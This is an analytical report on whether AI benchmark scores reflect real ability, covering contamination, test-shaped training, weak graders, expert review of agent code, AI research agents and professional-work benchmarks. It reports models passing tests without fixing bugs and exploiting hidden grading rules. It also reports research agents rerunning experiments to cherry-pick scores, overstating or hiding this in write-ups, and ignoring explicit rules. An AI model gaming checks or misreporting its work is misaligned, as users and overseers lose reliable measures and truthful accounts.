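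To check that the changes hadn't simply made the tasks harder, the researchers also changed 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, whereas the changes had lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2 points. This check is useful but small, since a proportional loss would have been only four or five tasks. Renaming also keeps the model from using knowledge that would help at work. An employer whose software runs on Django benefits from a programmer who knows Django well.

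*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks whose fixes had probably been in a model's training data and left the remaining tasks unchanged. The best system's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the top ten systems as of October 2025 lost between 5% and 12% of their original scores. Losses were at least 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but at most 25 of those tasks remained. The overall loss was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025. Contamination therefore inflated the best scores by a few points but can't account for most of the progress on this benchmark.

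### Training tasks shaped like the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still build training tasks that are very similar to the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check for overlap between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check finds copies and close paraphrases, but it isn't meant to find new tasks with the same layout, tools and kind of grader as the test.

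Testing on unseen questions, the usual precaution, doesn't help much. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by RL on a benchmark's training questions scored almost the same as models trained directly on its test questions. This suggests that memorizing test questions adds little to the score, but it also means that unseen questions from the same benchmark can't show whether a model learned the subject or the benchmark's form.

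Researchers therefore alter the tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, and updates the hidden tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the models may have remembered particular tasks and an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone. The comparison has no control like Chen and colleagues' fresh tasks.

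Another approach is to give every model the same practice before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, did this with one solved example and a short run of RL on the test questions, rewarding each model for matching its own most common answer. Before this practice, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original in mathematics. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although a model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 kept an advantage.

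Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But the practice they used was RL on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the original model some of what the others had learned. It may also have brought out memorized answers, since the original model could complete half of MATH-500. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, which suggests that recall isn't the whole explanation.

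The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not RL. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. On a test made from the site's questions, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most. The gains didn't carry over to broader tests.

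### Passing the grader without doing the task

Hidden tests check only some of what a program does, so an incomplete fix can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without resolving the issue, which overstated their performance by 2.3%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the passing fixes were wrong.

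Those figures include honest mistakes. An agent that overlooks a case and an agent that writes code only to pass the tests can both pass the grader, and in RL both would get the full reward. Telling them apart usually requires reading the trajectories. For example, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, searched every model's tool calls for attempts to look up the solution.

Trajectories can also include hidden grading rules that a task's instructions leave out. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a specific range that the instructions don't mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges when asked to list its instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in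 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 (1.6%) for its predecessor.

The chorale is weak evidence by itself, because music textbooks also give vocal ranges and an automatic judge did the counting. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the rule. The model may have seen the tests, or RL on very similar tasks may have rewarded behavior that passes them. In either case, a user who asks for something slightly different from the benchmark gets worse work.

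### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified the standard test of coding agents, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. After a similar audit of Pro, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

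| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in total | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed | 286 that an automatic filter had flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers |
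| Share of all tasks | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

Most of the faults lower scores. In 49 of the 138 Verified tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other errors that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven faulty tasks had other problems.

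A benchmark with faults like these understates the ability of a model that hasn't seen the answers and increases the advantage of having seen them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of Django. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain fixes from memory.

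OpenAI's audit of Verified looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores. Weak tests, which raise scores, are more likely among the 362 tasks it didn't examine. In Pro, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent reviewers and 9.4% according to the engineers. Pro's other common faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which mostly make a task harder.

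The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprisingly high if about 30% of the tasks are broken. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests can explain up to 30 of the 56 and 69 of the 105, which leaves at least 26 or 36 tasks that the model passed despite a fault that should have made them harder. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or learned them in training. OpenAI doesn't say which, although in February it had found much less contamination in Pro than in Verified.

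OpenAI now recommends that experienced software developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. In February it also called for more privately written tests, citing GDPval as an example. Other companies have kept the public benchmarks and tried to correct for contamination. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screens several versions of SWE-bench for tasks its models seem to have memorized and leaves those out of its main results.

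### Whether companies build environments after the tests

Sutskever gave Patel no examples of companies taking ideas for environments from the tests. In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, went further in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He wrote that teams at AI labs inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks and that "training on the test set is a new art form," but he gave no examples there either.

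The market for environments offers more concrete evidence. Barber and Denain report that Prime Intellect, which has a public collection of environments, offers to pay for new ones, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A founder they interviewed described the simpler coding environments as similar to SWE-bench Verified, with the same two kinds of tests. Amazon trained Rufus-Air, described earlier, on a dataset with the benchmark τ²-Bench in its name. So some developers openly model their training on benchmarks, which differs somewhat from the inadvertent habit that Sutskever described.

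This evidence is less informative about the largest companies. According to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), Prime Intellect serves mainly smaller developers, while the leading labs buy privately or build their own environments. The amount they spend is also uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, but *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the investment firm Wing VC, puts the company's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so competing labs may well be training on some of the same tasks.

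Environments and benchmarks can also resemble each other because the people building them independently choose the same sources. Public code repositories, for example, supply real problems with tests already attached, so both groups use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs choose work that is valuable and easy to measure. Benchmark designers look for much the same qualities.

Differences between scores on public and fresh tests are hard to interpret. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected new tasks of the same type as SWE-bench's. The best system solved 19.25% of them, at a time when leading systems solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified. Familiarity with the projects explains little of this 40-point gap, because performance on the new tasks was only about four points better for projects that SWE-bench also uses (22.96%) than for other projects (18.89%). Verified may simply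 be easier, since human reviewers had removed many unfair tasks from it. The fresh tasks also have the same format as the old ones, so they can reveal contamination but not training shaped by that format. MaxxBench's altered tasks are better suited to detecting such training, but the results above cover only two models, both from Chinese developers.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting, even though contestants repeatedly used the same tests. This is some evidence against the worry, but choosing among models by their scores is a much weaker influence than training a model on thousands of tasks built to resemble the test.

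### When training on similar tasks is legitimate

A company that sells a coding agent would want to train it on real bug reports even if no benchmark existed. If a benchmark is a fair sample of a job, training on other tasks from that job should raise both the benchmark score and the agent's ability to do the job. In that case, the resemblance between environment and benchmark is a sign that both are realistic.

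Practice can also correct a score that is too low. Wang and Heckel tested models on a benchmark that involved diagnosing patients from their histories, examinations and laboratory results. Models that hadn't been fine-tuned did badly at first. After the same short practice as in mathematics, without a separate set of medical training examples, their accuracy was comparable to doctors'. New employees also get time to learn an employer's forms and procedures, so a test that allows some practice may be more realistic than one that allows none.

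The strength of this defence depends on the sample, and SWE-bench Verified is a narrow sample of programming. Wu, He and colleagues looked at 61 tasks that all of the top ten systems had solved, although the fixes were probably not in their training data. In 49 tasks the fix changed a single file, and in 21 the description hinted at the solution. Training on more tasks like these would make an agent better at small repairs that are already partly diagnosed, which is useful but leaves out much of what programmers do. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that coding environments are starting to include other tools programmers use, such as issue trackers.

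The grader also has to reflect what the job requires. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some are better designed, and RL that rewards only passing doesn't train a model to prefer the better designs. Privately written tests keep the answers out of the training data, but a developer who knows the format can still build environments that copy it, with graders that leave the same things unchecked.

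## Work that passes automated tests, judged by experts

Evaluators can find out what a grader misses by showing work that passed to the people who would normally accept or reject it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with agents' solutions to tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its four reviewers were active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the software testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

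The maintainers reviewed 296 changes from five models: Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests and 31 had failed; METR included the failures to check the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them which changes were human-written. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

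### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had merged every one of them. On average they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals probably concerned final details on which one reviewer is stricter than another. A model's changes face the same strictness, and it would be unfair to count all of it against the model. METR therefore divides each model's result by the human one:

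adjusted rate = share of attempts accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. The automated grader's pass rate needs no adjustment because the grader passes all the human changes.

Across the five models, the grader's pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before correcting for inconsistent reviewers and 24.2 points above it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%, which the correction raises to about 34%. After the correction, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the changes that passed the tests. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

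The correction assumes that a model's change as good as a human one also has a 68% chance of acceptance. Maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, since these are part of their projects' history. That would make the 68% too high and the adjusted rates too low. But METR also asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favoured the models.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every attempt that failed the hidden tests. Its check supports this, because the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 issues. But METR didn't choose those issues at random, and the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark had found many overly strict tests. If the tests reject more good fixes than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

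### Reasons for refusal

Some refusals were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others involved changes that passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the reported problem. If all the refusals had been about style, the benchmark would still have measured whether a model can fix bugs, but these more serious faults show that a model can pass the tests without fixing the bug.

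METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The models' scores were still roughly half those from the automated grader, so minor finishing details don't explain most of the gap.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which it passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet, yet its acceptance rate hardly rose, because many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

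METR's main reservation is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The reservation is most persuasive for code quality, where a comment such as "use the existing helper function" might be enough. It is less persuasive when the change doesn't solve the problem, because a maintainer first has to spend time finding a fault that the tests missed.

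### Whether the gap is growing

The automated grader's scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The difference also depends on which models and projects METR includes. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the grader's scores. METR calls this weak evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly, which seems right.

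The 24-point gap is consistent with an earlier comparison from 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's solutions to 18 tasks and found that code which passed the tests still wasn't ready to merge. The reviewers knew the code was AI-written and had no human changes for comparison, so the later study is more reliable. But the earlier tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later sample. The 24-point gap therefore comes from small repairs, and larger changes give a model more chances to break a convention or misunderstand the design. METR adds that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early-2025 trial.

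### Inventing a training method

A maintainer judges a change against a problem that somebody has already described, but much of the work in research is deciding what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

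On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower and seems to combine earlier methods that Sol had access to. Sol's share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that didn't come from the method. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, and Owen's full report of the same title (2026) puts it at 2% of SDPO's gain.

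Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which exploits chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. The agents' records show that both recognized this. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

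Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that the models still have difficulty both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

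This was a single task with a high standard, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that human researchers try don't lead to one. A typical researcher with the same computing time might also have failed to match it. The overstated write-ups are a more general concern because they would cause trouble on easier tasks too.

### Two papers rejected by the researchers who knew the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human experts as graders. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access to write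 a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
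| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents scored low despite proposing directions much like the ones the original authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach in the next five and a half days. The final papers presented negative results from experiments too small to support them.

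More time or money probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents finished early and spent less than half of their model budget. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI tools, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running better experiments. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

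These results make it seem less likely that feedback would close the gap in METR's code study. But maintainers usually ask for a specific change, while a reviewer who calls an experiment unconvincing leaves the author to design a better one. The agents may be able to make a requested change but not work out what a better experiment would be.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the failures recurred, so the choice of model or software doesn't seem to explain them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about whether AI will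 soon improve itself. They also report that some of their co-authors think the agents failed because they lacked creativity, while others think the agents had become locked into an early conclusion.

### Time horizons of up to 27 hours

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a much more favourable picture. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, double about every 3.6 months.

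To find a model's horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task's length, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail about half of 27-hour tasks. If b is 1, its chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 7 hours, 95% for tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% for tasks of about 16 minutes.

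The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are all off in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

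The choice of grader can matter even more. In the March study, METR calculated horizons for the same five models from the hidden tests and from the maintainers' verdicts:

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
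| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Each model scored higher than the one before it on the automated tests, but GPT-5 did no better than a model more than a year older when maintainers judged the work. A reanalysis of the study is titled *Are LLM merge rates not getting better?*, which is a reasonable question given the results for these five models. The increase from 2 to 8 minutes depends heavily on Sonnet 4.5, and METR considers the data too noisy to compare growth rates.

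### How both kinds of result can hold

The November report and the expert reviews mostly measure different kinds of work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. In optimization, an agent can make a change, measure the result, keep the change if it helps and try again. It doesn't need good judgment about which idea is best if it can test a hundred of them. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such measure of whether they had answered the research question.

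Models are also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks, but they started from a low level. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. A model can improve a great deal at this task before it designs a test worth using. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

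A checkable score isn't always enough, though. The agents in Epoch AI's test could measure how well each training method worked, but they still failed. Each measurement required an expensive training run, and chance affected the result, so they couldn't try everything. They also had to beat a method that was already strong. Trial and error works best when attempts are cheap, measurements are accurate and small improvements add up. Software optimization usually meets these conditions, much more often than inventing a training method does.

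The standards differ as well. A time horizon requires success on half the attempts. The maintainers required code they would be willing to maintain, and the conference reviewers required a result that other specialists would want to read. Horizons also appear to be shorter inside companies, where the work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work with estimates in the style of METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This comparison is less direct than METR's own, because the estimates are based on a general index of model ability and the companies may define a task differently.

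Some of the difference comes from the age of the models. The newest one in the code study came out in September 2025, and stronger models have appeared since Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents. Joel Becker, one of the METR researchers behind the code study, argued that even large gaps close quickly when abilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the maintainers' horizon would take about nine and a half months to grow from 8 minutes to 50. But this assumes that it grows as fast as the horizon based on tests, which the code study couldn't establish. The test-based horizon would also have grown by then, so the maintainers' horizon would still lag behind it.

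Agents that can't complete a research project alone can still speed one up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a fixed, measurable goal, and a person directed the work.

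Estimates for a whole company are less certain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this well. Still, a doubling would be compatible with the rejected papers, because people at Anthropic can choose the questions and discard bad results while agents write the code and run the experiments.

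Kapoor and Narayanan think the parts of the work that agents do badly will limit the overall gain. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up only part of a process. Suppose agents do 80% of a research project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it goes about 4.8 times faster. That would still be an enormous change for a research lab. The gain depends on how much of the work agents can't do, and two rejected papers are too few to estimate that share.

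Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and labs have concentrated their RL. If the skills that models gain there carried over fully to research judgment, it should have improved along with them. The evidence so far looks more like partial transfer, with slower gains on work that RL can't easily reward. But none of these studies compares a model before and after RL, so they can't show how much RL contributed to the gains in either kind of work.

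## How models do on paid professional work

Software repairs and research papers are only a small part of paid work. Two tests published in October 2025 cover many more occupations, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored very differently on them. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared models' work with a human expert's, and GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), models were given whole freelance projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7% of them to a standard a client would accept.

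### Blind comparisons in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, for a total of 44, including film editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work.

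*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI, summarizes one of the tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a quote to a prospective customer. The model gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produce the quote as a spreadsheet.

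For each task, OpenAI ran every model three times, and three graders from the occupation compared each result with the expert's version. A model therefore gets nine verdicts on the quote. If graders prefer its spreadsheet in three and call one a tie, it scores 4 out of 9, or 44%. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The files were unlabeled, but the comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because models have recognizable styles and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

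The published results cover 220 tasks, for which OpenAI released the requests and reference files. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6% wins or ties. It was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

More recent results are harder to compare with human work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its newest major model, lists dozens of benchmark results but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of the public tasks, found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a judge would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. In the version of this adaptation that Brand and Burnham describe, another model judges the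 results and no human work is included, so it can't update the 74% figure.

### How much time a win rate saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a win rate is worth to a professional who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

On the 220 tasks, professionals averaged 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time with it is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster than the professional, but a professional using GPT-5 is only 1.12 times faster than one working without it. At these times, a model needs a win rate of about 28% before trying it saves time. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so it would have slowed the professional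 down.

This treats every loss as useless, which is too harsh. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and about half acceptable but weaker than the human version. They judged the other 23% to be better than the human version. A professional willing to use acceptable work would have to redo at most about 18% of the tasks (0.61 × 0.29) and would finish roughly twice as fast.

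But about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or almost 2% of all its results, were catastrophic, for instance a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes and assumes that the reviewer always notices them.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, paid 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork an average of $41 for samples of past work. After adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects to use as tasks, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Each includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

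In one task, the client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone in place of its emerald-cut one. The agent gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. They decide by majority whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics, but an agent could meet every criterion and still deliver work that no professional would submit.

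*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings but still failed. Its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

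Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives these scores, which correspond to whole numbers of projects:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Manus 1.0 (best at launch) | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

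The leaderboard has no entries for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. Scale AI gives no margin of error, but if the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate would probably lie between 11% and 20%. Its first published score was 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted that test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

An automation rate of 15.8% may not save a client much. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, an attempt would save an average of 15.8% of the mean project price of $633, or about $100. The test allowed it to spend up to $150 per project, and a client would also have to check the work. At least at launch, successes tended to be on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects then, but only 1.2% of their total value. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit the model would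 do much better.

### Why one model scores 39% and 1.7%

Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #1* attributes the tests' conflicting results to the content and context of their tasks. Content seems to be the main reason. Most GDPval tasks require research and writing and typically produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. Brand and Burnham point out that Mazeika and colleagues needed projects whose results evaluators could see or hear in a web viewer, so their projects lean towards 3D models, video, product design and architecture.

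When the Remote Labor Index launched, agents already did well on the parts that resemble GDPval, such as writing reports and programming charts, and on some audio and image work. On other work they often failed in basic ways. About 18% of all deliverables had corrupted or otherwise unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes. Many agents couldn't check their own work, because checking it required looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

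Project length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon of the kind METR calculates for software would therefore mean little for these projects.

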